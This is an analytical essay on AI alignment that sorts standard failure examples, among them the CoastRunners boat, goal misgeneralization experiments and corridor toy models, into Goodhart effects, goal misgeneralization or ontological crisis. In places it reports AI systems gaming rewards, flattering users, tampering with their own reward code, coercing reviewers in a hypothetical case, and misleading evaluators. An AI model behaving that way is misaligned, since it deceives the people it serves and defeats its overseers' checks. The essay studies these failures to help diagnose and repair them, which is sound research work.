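# Ontological crisis, Goodhart effect or goal misgeneralization? Diagnosing the standard examples of AI alignment failure

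## The three diagnoses and the ideas behind them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its literature relies on a few standard examples. A boat in a racing game circles for points instead of racing. A game-playing agent runs past the coin it was rewarded for reaching in training. Engineers tune a language model against an automatic score until the score no longer measures what they wanted it to measure. In a thought experiment, a diamond-making machine learns quantum physics.

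Writers usually give each example one of three labels: Goodhart effect, goal misgeneralization or ontological crisis. The labels come from different decades and partly from different disciplines. Each refers to a fault in a different part of the system, so the diagnosis affects which repair is likely to work. More varied training helps little if the designer rewards the wrong thing, but it is more likely to help than a better reward if the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct one.

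### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, as de Blanc (2011) uses the word in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A courier delivering parcels, for example, is an agent. The courier's *policy* is the rule that determines the action in each situation, such as ringing at a closed gate or leaving the parcel next door if there is a dog. In an AI agent, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings.

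*Reward* is a number that scores an agent's behaviour, like a courier's bonus for each parcel delivered. During *training*, designers use this kind of feedback to adjust the agent's policy. *Deployment* comes afterwards, when the agent does real work without that feedback, using the policy it learned in training. Reinforcement learning is training by reward. When nobody can write the reward down as a formula, engineers often train a second network, called a *reward model*, on people's judgements of which outputs are better, and use its scores as the reward.

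A *world model* is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, like the courier's mental map of the town. In the alignment literature, an agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. The courier's ontology includes streets, doors and parcels, but not molecules. A *utility function* gives each state in the ontology a number, with higher numbers for better states. For example, a dry parcel in the customer's hands might get ten and a parcel in the hedge two. Unlike reward, which reaches the agent from outside, a utility function ranks states of the world as the agent models them.

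Most trained networks contain no identifiable utility function, so researchers often speak of the goal that fits the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines a goal without requiring an internal representation of one. Following earlier work, it also distinguishes three objectives. The *intended objective*, which the paper calls "ideal", is what the designers want (customers get their parcels). The *design objective* is the reward or score they use to build the system (a bonus for each scan at a doorstep). It is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The *behavioural objective*, which the paper calls "revealed", is the goal that best describes what the finished system does.

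### Ontological crisis: the link between goal and world model

The term *ontological crisis* comes from de Blanc's paper, which starts from a programmer who writes a utility function by hand and so can define it only over an ontology he or she understands. But an agent that could never revise its ontology would not be very powerful, so a capable agent will at some point upgrade or replace the one it started with. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent does this and its goal, defined in terms of the old ontology, has no clear meaning in the new one.

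De Blanc describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The region's temperature hasn't changed, but the agent cannot work out how well it is doing because its utility function needs an input that the model no longer provides.

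In this story, only the link between the goal and the world model has failed. The goal was right, the agent received no misleading feedback, and it knows more than before. *Model-based Utility Functions*, also from 2011, describes a closely related failure in which the link never forms. An agent learns its world model from experience, but the descriptions in its utility function may match no structure in what it learns. The agent then fails or keeps searching for something that fits. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives the human parallel of a believer who loses faith in God and whose motives, formed within the old view of life, stop making sense.

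A designer can avoid an ontological crisis by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and always maximizes the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the outside world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. Relying on such a proxy can lead to Goodhart effects. De Blanc prefers to translate the old utility function into the new ontology.

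### Goodhart effect: the link between proxy and true objective

The name "Goodhart effect" comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls studying whether the public's demand for money was predictable while he worked at the Bank of England. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable statistical relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for replacing direct controls on lending with control through interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but it held for narrow money. In other developed countries too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart wrote in what he calls a "jocular footnote" that once a government relies on a statistical regularity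 for control, the regularity collapses.

The version used in AI now is looser. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, mentions neither governments nor regularities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented the law as one source of reward hacking. A designer picks an objective that seems highly correlated with the task, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the effect across a wide range of environments. It dates the law to 1984, when Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* appeared as a book chapter.

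Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, tightened the idea again. For them a *Goodhart effect* happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The word "causes" is important here. A proxy that never tracked the goal is just a bad proxy; a Goodhart effect needs one that was informative until somebody pushed on it. They separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

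- *Regressional*: choosing the highest proxy values also chooses the largest errors in the proxy. The applicant with the best test score is probably able, and probably also had a lucky day.
- *Extremal*: optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An anemometer reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails there.
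- *Causal*: an action taken to raise the proxy changes or bypasses the causal path that tied it to the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the grades and adds nothing to anyone's learning.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of proxy. In a story that may not be historical, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more of them.

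The regressional type differs from the other three in that choosing a higher proxy value still yields a higher true value on average. Let the proxy be M = G + X, where G is the true value and X an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The best estimate of G is then half of M, so an applicant who scores four points above average is, in expectation, only two points better than average. Every inexact proxy exaggerates in this way. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not Goodhart's law. The objection has some force if "Goodhart" means that optimization backfires, and less if it means only that the proxy becomes a worse guide. Usage has also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four types to coding agents, defines the regressional type as a correlation that holds in training and degrades under optimization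 pressure, which is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant mean by extremal.

Goodhart effects also vary in severity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero and further optimization becomes useless, from a strong one, in which the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm. Which regime applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme, compared with how often the goal itself is. If extreme gaps are common enough, optimizing hard for the proxy mostly finds options that score high because of error.

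The related term *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving what the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, and treats long-windedness, flattery of users and tampering with the evaluator as ways of exploiting the gap between proxy reward and true objective. However, a Goodhart effect is a change in the relation between two quantities as optimization proceeds. Specification gaming doesn't require such a change, because an agent can also game a score that was a poor measure of the intended goal from the start.

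### Goal misgeneralization: the link between correct feedback and learned goal

An agent can fail even when the reward is right. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated landscape that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went along, and the agent learned to follow it, though following itself never earned a reward. When the partner was replaced with an "anti-expert", which always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too. It kept incurring penalties, even though its inputs included its recent rewards.

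This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system trained with correct feedback stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" both fitted everything that happened in training, so the feedback did not favour the intended goal. In such a case, which goal the system learns depends on chance and on the leanings of the network and training method, which researchers call inductive biases. The fault occurs in the step from correct feedback to the learned goal.

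By contrast, when the researchers flipped the same agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a *capability failure*, in which the system stops doing anything competent, so no goal can sensibly be attributed to it. Such a failure is often less harmful than competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually ends with a reward of zero or one, whereas the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert ended with a reward far below zero.

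*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, which an early version of the paper called "objective robustness failure", a term Evan Hubinger had used in 2020. Rohin Shah proposed the current name, and Langosco and colleagues adopted it in 2022, partly so that readers would not confuse the phenomenon with a badly specified reward.

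Recent overviews tend to use only two categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment either to an incorrect specification, which produces specification gaming, or to an underspecified one, which can produce goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains misalignment through misspecified and misgeneralized goals. Neither overview treats ontological crisis as a separate category, perhaps because the idea was developed for agents with hand-written utility functions, while the overviews are about trained networks. The two categories can also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalize badly from it.

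### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. The term is often used as if it were a fourth diagnosis, but it describes a circumstance in which any of the three failures can occur. Blaming distribution shift for a failure therefore identifies when the failure began, but not what went wrong.

Goal misgeneralization is the diagnosis most closely tied to a change of environment, since Langosco and colleagues include one in their definition. The agent can cause the change itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gathers apples on a grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, the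 agent often destroyed every monster, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have the problem.

Optimization can produce a shift too. In the extremal type of Goodhart effect, the search for high scores moves the system away from the cases where the proxy was reliable, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to out-of-sample prediction in statistics. The regressional type needs no shift, because the errors are already in ordinary data. An ontological crisis can happen with or without a shift. Unfamiliar observations may force an agent to give up its old model, but de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could also run into trouble in an unchanged room if its model of physics changed.

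## Questions that separate the three diagnoses

Two of the three diagnoses concern gaps between objectives. Goodhart effects, like specification gaming, involve a gap between the intended objective and the design objective. Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to a gap between the design objective and the behavioural objective. Many writers call the first gap outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. An ontological crisis fits neither category, since all three objectives may agree until the agent changes its world model.

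Terms in the literature can mislead. Langosco and colleagues call the design objective the "intended objective". They use the term for the reward on which the agent trains, because they assume that the designers wrote the reward they wanted. Shah and colleagues treat goals as relative to a setting. A system's behaviour in training usually fits several goals, and its behaviour in a test may fit only some of them, so on their account a system has no single behavioural objective that holds everywhere.

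### One corridor, three faults

In an invented example, a corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10. An agent starts in cell 5 and moves one cell left or right at each step, for at most 50 steps. The designers want it to collect a gem quickly. Collecting the gem earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

In version (a), the gem is always in cell 10 during training. For the test, the designers move it to cell 2. The agent walks to cell 10 and earns 0.

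In version (b), the gem stays in cell 10, but a pad in cell 4 pays 1 each time the agent steps onto it. By stepping on and off, the agent earns 1 every second step, or about 25 in 50 steps, against 10 for going straight to the gem. Training on this reward produces an agent that loops. (Looping until the last moment and then running for the gem would earn about 32, which is even better by the score and hardly prompt.)

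Version (c) involves no training. Programmers write the goal by hand, assigning 1 to being in cell 10 and 0 to being anywhere else. The agent later adopts a more accurate world model, in which its position is a continuous distance along the corridor rather than a numbered cell. Its utility function takes a cell number as input, which the new model doesn't contain.

### Three ways of sorting failures

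One way to sort failures is to compare the objectives. In (a), the agent gets no reward for standing in an empty cell 10, so the gap is between the design objective and the behaviour. In (b), the gap is between what the designers want and what they reward. The comparison is easy in these cases because the reward is a short formula that anyone can apply to any corridor. It is harder when the reward comes from human judgements, because somebody has to decide what the judges would have said about situations they never saw. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a 2022 essay, points out that there may be many reasonable answers when the new situation is very different from training. For this reason, researchers disagree about how to classify an imagined code-writing system that coerces its reviewers after training, although they judged all its work correctly during training.

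Another way is to look only at the feedback the system received. If some of it was incorrect, the designers have a specification problem. If it was all correct and the system still behaves badly in a new situation, the system generalized badly. This test doesn't require guessing at hypothetical rewards for new situations, but it does require deciding what makes feedback correct. Every reward in (a) went to an agent that had just collected the gem, so the feedback was correct by the usual standard. A stricter standard counts feedback as correct only if it rewards the right action solely when the agent takes it for the right reason. The feedback in (a) fails that standard because it also rewarded an agent that was merely heading for cell 10. Developers usually cannot apply the stricter standard today, though Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools, which examine a network's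 internal computation, could help them select models that produce good outputs for good reasons.

Sorting by root cause means asking whether the training rewards or the system's inductive biases were mainly responsible. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes to measure this by how much the rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were mainly responsible if correcting a few data points would have been enough, while the inductive biases were if the misbehaviour would have survived most changes to the rewards. The essay calls this classification rough because both factors contribute to every action, and it doesn't specify how large the required change must be before the inductive biases count as mainly responsible.

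### Five questions

None of these approaches has a place for an ontological crisis, and each depends on a choice that two careful people could make differently. Five narrower questions cover all three diagnoses and show where such a choice comes in:

1. Does the goal still have a meaning in the agent's current world model?
2. Does the bad behaviour score high or low on the design objective?
3. Was the feedback right on the data used in training?
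4. Did the agent's competence survive?
5. Which repair would work?

The question about meaning comes first because if the answer is no, the next question can't be answered. In (c), the design objective is the hand-written utility function, which assigns no score to a position measured in metres. In (a) and (b), the reward is still well defined. This question is often hard to answer for a trained network, because nobody can identify where or in what terms the network stores a goal. In such cases, an ontological crisis is a hypothesis about the network's internals, and bad behaviour alone is weak evidence for it.

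If the goal still has a meaning, the agent's score on the reward separates the other two diagnoses in simple cases. Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that unintended behaviour scores highly under a misspecified objective and poorly under goal misgeneralization. The looping agent scores 25, and the agent that walks to the empty cell scores 0. *Outer vs inner misalignment* adds that the behaviour must also be undesirable. Otherwise, an agent that did what people wanted but got a low score from a badly designed reward would count as misaligned.

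A high score establishes specification gaming but not a Goodhart effect. To find a Goodhart effect in (b), the designers would have to record both the reward and the number of gems collected during training. Early on, when agents wander around and touch the pad only in passing, those with higher rewards might also collect more gems. Once some agents discover the loop, higher reward would go with fewer gems, and finding this reversal would justify the Goodhart label.

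The score is also ambiguous when an agent tampers with the reward itself. If it overwrites the counter that records its points, the counter shows a high score, while the original reward formula would give a low one. Anyone reporting the score needs to say which of these they used. *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts such tampering in a category of its own, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

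The training feedback needs a separate question because the design objective can give a high score to behaviour that training never rewarded. If the pad appears only in the test corridor, an agent with some unrelated fault might pace back and forth across it. The design objective would score this behaviour highly, so it would look like specification gaming. But the agent never received the pad's rewards in training, so they could not have shaped its behaviour, and removing them would not change the agent. By contrast, the training signal itself was at fault in an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them better at giving correct answers.

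In some cases, the answer to the feedback question is "no" but a further diagnosis is still needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes systems trained in environments that rewarded minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally these systems went on to tamper with their own code to modify their reward function. The flawed rewards explain the flattery, but the spread to tampering came from how the systems generalized.

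### Did competence survive?

Telling a wrong goal from a capability failure requires a standard for when behaviour is coherent enough to count as pursuing a goal. The two main papers on goal misgeneralization define this standard formally, but in different ways.

Langosco and colleagues build on a distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A system can be described as a *device*, by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by saying what it is trying to achieve. Both descriptions can fit the same system, but one may explain its behavior much more simply. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A mechanical description of the network in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.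 A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

To turn this into a number, an observer lists possible goals and possible devices and gives each a weight in advance. For a given path through the environment, let

A = the sum, over all goals, of (weight of the goal) × (probability that an agent with this goal takes the path),

D = the sum, over all devices, of (weight of the device) × (probability that this device takes the path).

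If the observer initially considers the two kinds of description equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D). Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a policy's reward in the new environment is low and A is greater than D on average over the paths the policy takes there.

They checked the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. After the goal moved, paths that led efficiently to its old position received a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Paths imitating a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere received about 0.07. Correct paths to the moved goal also received 0.9999, so the low reward is needed to tell a misgeneralizing agent from a successful one. The researchers generated all these paths by fixed rules rather than taking them from trained networks, so the check shows that the formula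 works on clear-cut cases but does not show whether it works on messy ones.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without probabilities. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly relative to learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.

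This definition covers any system that learns, and one of the paper's examples has no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It learns weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night, then picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples, she twice took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with a stop. Those choices show a strong dislike of stops and little else, so the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit them equally well. An assistant that learns these weights will look for expensive night flights. It is capable of the intended goal, because changing two of its weights would make it choose as Alice would, but it isn't capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its three features records them.

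The definitions can disagree about a single agent, as in version (a) of the corridor. Suppose the observer considers ten goals, one for each cell, with equal weights, and expects an agent to walk straight to its goal. Only the goal "cell 10" predicts the walk from 5 to 10, so A is 1/10. Suppose the devices are rules that choose left or right based only on the previous step, again with equal weights. A quarter of these rules step right at the start and keep stepping right, so D is 1/4. The probability of an agent is then 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%, so the failure doesn't qualify as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. In a maze with many turns, a device would need the right response in many more situations, so D would shrink and the verdict would probably change. Changing the observer's weights could also change the verdict. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence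 on the observer as part of what agency means.

Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, the diagnosis of the same case depends on whether the agent could have reached cell 2. All its successful walks in training went right, so it may never have learned to walk left. If a few examples are enough to teach it, (a) is goal misgeneralization, but if teaching it takes as long as training a new agent, (a) is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues don't require this ability. They count an agent that skilfully reaches the wrong place as a case of goal misgeneralization whether or not it could have reached the right one. The extra condition seems worth having because it affects the choice of repair, since an agent that lacks a skill has to learn it whatever its goal.

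Both definitions are hard to apply to large systems. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. A reader also points out, in a comment on *Outer vs inner misalignment*, that any policy is optimal for some reward function, however contrived, so judging that an agent is still competent relies on a list of goals that somebody finds reasonable.

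Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for coherence directly. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairings, although nothing in training had required a consistent ranking. The mazes are deliberately simple, and an agent could rank objects consistently while often failing to reach either. Still, the result gives some support to speaking of goals outside the training situations, at least for agents of this kind.

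### Which repair would work?

A diagnosis is most useful if it predicts what will fix the problem. If the agent in (a) can walk left after brief tuning, its fault lies in its goal. In that case, three candidate repairs give different results in the three corridors.

| Repair | (a) Gem moves | (b) Pad pays | (c) Cells disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the gem's position in training | Works, if the variation is frequent enough | Fails: looping still earns 25 against 10 | Irrelevant: there is no training |
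| Stop paying for the pad | Irrelevant: there is no pad | Works: looping now earns 0 | Irrelevant: there is no pad |
| Translate the goal into the new world model | Irrelevant: the reward is still well defined | Irrelevant: the reward is still well defined | Works, if a good translation exists |

Other changes to the reward would not help much with (a) either. If the reward for the gem were 100 instead of 10, walking to cell 10 would still earn the maximum in every training episode, so the agent would have no more reason to look for the gem.

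*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how much variation (a) needs. It separates training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal doesn't reduce the agent's reward from *distinguishing* levels, in which it can. Suppose the gem is in cell 2 in 1% of training corridors and in cell 10 in the rest. An agent that always walks to cell 10 earns 9.9 on average, out of a possible 10. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible result may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, some policy that counts as good enough in training will pursue the wrong goal in deployment. The theorem does not establish whether training will find such a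 policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of what it could have been, a shortfall known as *regret*. An adversary choosing corridors for the agent in (a) would keep putting the gem in cell 2, where the regret is 10, until the agent went there. They prove that a policy that is nearly optimal by this standard is also nearly optimal in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes misgeneralized too. The argument depends on the reward being reliable in the distinguishing levels. If the designers varied the gem's position but left a pad that gives reward in some of those corridors, they would fix the problem in (a) but cause the one in (b).

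For (c), de Blanc proposes a method for the translation and tests it on a similar corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that there are five. The method maps each new state to the old ones as a set of probabilities, and gives it the expected utility of the old states it maps to. It searches for the map that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for what the agent will see and for what its moves will do. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the middle cell was split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, which matches intuition.

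The ends were easy to match because the agent could see when it had reached one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also applies only to models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc leaves continuous models to later work. The agent in (c) has just adopted a continuous model, so its designers know what kind of repair it needs but cannot use this method as it is.

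## The racing boat that circles for points

CoastRunners is a video game about racing boats. Most players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained a reinforcement learning agent with those points as its reward.

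OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

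More important for the diagnosis, the post also reports that the loop earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course normally. If the agent had only beaten mediocre players, a better racer might have outscored the loop. Since no normal run could match it, even flawless training on this score would have led the agent away from the finish line.

### The five questions applied to the boat

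The game computes the score from the targets hit, outside the agent, so a change in the agent's world model could not have left the score undefined. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests such a change. An ontological crisis would need a different kind of boat, for instance one whose programmers defined its goal in terms of laps and which later adopted a world model that did not include laps.

The behaviour scored high on the design objective during training, so the fault was in the feedback. The game awarded points for each target in the lagoon, although hitting one brought the boat no nearer to the finish. It counted the points correctly by its own rules, so this was not a bug, but the points were the wrong measure of racing.

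The timing of the boat's circles is evidence that the agent is competent, since an agent that had stopped doing anything coherent would not keep meeting three targets at the moment they reappear. Someone who watched a recording without seeing the score might still diagnose a capability failure, because the boat is on fire and facing the wrong way. The result even succeeded in demonstrating that a learning algorithm can maximize a given number. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, says that such behaviour in general is a good sign about the algorithm but points to a problem with the reward.

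OpenAI suggests three repairs. The agent could imitate human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to complete the course. People could evaluate its episodes, and OpenAI speculates that even a small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Or a system could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function that puts finishing first. The post reports no test of any of these on the boat. But all three change the source of the objective, which is the right thing to change if the reward is at fault, since more training on the same score would at best have made the circling more efficient.

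### Is it a Goodhart effect, and of which type?

The answers so far establish that the boat is a case of specification gaming. People usually also call it a Goodhart effect, which requires that the score was a fair guide to racing until somebody optimized it hard. It probably was, because anyone who follows the course passes targets on the way, so among ordinary players a higher score would tend to go with covering more of the course.

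However, OpenAI's post contains no training curve that compares points with progress. It contrasts two kinds of play but doesn't show a correlation breaking down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments on other systems in which the proxy and the true reward both rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The paper also lists the boat as an example of reward hacking, but not among the cases with a curve.

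If the Goodhart label is right, the question is which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types applies. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who both worked on the DeepMind post, argue for the extremal type. They say the intended strategy is a *local maximum* of the proxy, meaning that it scores higher than similar strategies but not higher than all strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean run earns 1,000 points, a run that misses a target earns 950, and one that turns back for a target and then runs out of time earns 980. Every small departure from racing loses points, so the score looks like a sound measure of racing if only small departures are considered. The circling strategy, at 1,200, is the *global maximum*, and the agent reaches it only by abandoning the course. The score no longer tracks the true objective there because circling is outside the range of play the designers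 had in mind.

This argument seems right in outline, though nobody has measured whether racing was a local maximum. The designers wanted a quick finish, but a boat that slows down slightly to catch one more target gains points and loses time, so the fastest run may not have been even a local maximum of the score. The extremal diagnosis would still hold, because it requires only that points and progress went together in ordinary racing but not in the lagoon.

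Krakovna and Kumar reserve the causal Goodhart category for tampering, so on their account the boat is not a causal case, because it left its score counter alone. One of their examples is a simulated environment in which an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area but can alter the reward function so that rocks count as well. The causal reading of the boat still deserves more credit than it usually gets. In normal play, progress along the course brings the boat to targets, and hitting targets produces points. The agent hit targets and scored points without making that progress, which sounds like the bypassed path of a causal Goodhart effect.

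One way to choose between the extremal and causal labels is to imagine an empty boat that drifts into the lagoon and bumps into targets. It too would collect points without making progress, so the score is a bad guide in that region of the game however a boat gets there. This favours the extremal label, which suggests keeping the agent close to human play. But the broader causal description is also true, and it suggests closing the path from targets to points that doesn't run through progress, for instance by awarding points for each target only once.

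The regressional reading fails because, if the score differed from racing skill only by random error, the highest scorer would still be a better racer than average. This boat didn't finish the race, and it earned points reliably on every circle of the lagoon. Krakovna and Kumar also reserve the regressional type for the gap that remains after designers have chosen the best reward their formalism allows. Here a better reward was available, since the designers could have rewarded finishing. The adversarial type doesn't fit either, because it requires a second agent with its own goals, and the boat had no goal apart from the score.

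### Two rewards that rank the same behaviour in opposite orders

Skalse and colleagues offer a definition that does not depend on any record of training. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under each. The pair is *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

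Switching from π to π′ then increases one reward and decreases the other. The following numbers for the boat are invented, except that the loop earns 20 percent more than a fast run, in line with OpenAI's comparison with human players.

| Policy | Points (proxy) | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Finish slowly | 900 | 5 |
| Finish quickly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 1,200 | 0 |

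Going from a quick finish to circling raises the points from 1,000 to 1,200 and lowers the value from 10 to 0, so the pair is hackable. Going from staying put to circling raises the points and leaves the value the same. The definition permits this because it is not a reversal.

Hackability depends on which policies are listed. Without the last row, points and value rank the remaining three policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' remark that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A weaker agent that couldn't time its circles might have gone round the course instead, with no one seeing a problem with the score.

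Spotting and excluding the lagoon would not have been enough. Suppose we keep the first three rows and add a boat that picks at random before the start, finishing quickly with probability 0.6 and otherwise staying put. On average it earns 600 points and a value of 6, while finishing slowly earns 900 points and a value of 5. Finishing slowly is therefore better by points but worse by value, although both rewards ranked the original three rows in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal.

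So nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, and we learn little about CoastRunners by calling its reward hackable, since the word means only that reward hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimization led to reward hacking in five. The boat is striking because its proxy ranked a behaviour that ordinary training could find above the one the designers most wanted.

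Leaving something out of a reward isn't always harmful. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot whose policy is a choice of which of three rooms to clean, and whose owner values the rooms equally. A reward that covers the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing included. The CoastRunners score omitted finishing the race, which was most of what the designers cared about.

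### Would a better-shaped reward have stopped the circling?

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the boat differently from OpenAI, in a way that affects how to fix the problem. They present it as a case of poorly designed *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. They say the agent received a shaping reward for hitting blocks along the track, and this changed the best policy from racing to circling.

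OpenAI describes no such added reward. The researchers used the game's own score in place of a reward for racing. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "shaping" for a term added to a task reward, which remains in place. By that definition, the targets would count as shaping only if the agent had also been rewarded for the race itself. DeepMind's description fits the game's design, in which the targets presumably guide players along the course, better than it fits OpenAI's training setup.

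The theory of shaping explains why the boat could score well by circling. The problem was known well before CoastRunners. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The slides illustrate the fault with an example in which each ordinary move has a reward of −1 and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. If 3 is added to the reward for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so a round trip earns 1. Given enough time, going back and forth earns more than reaching the goal.

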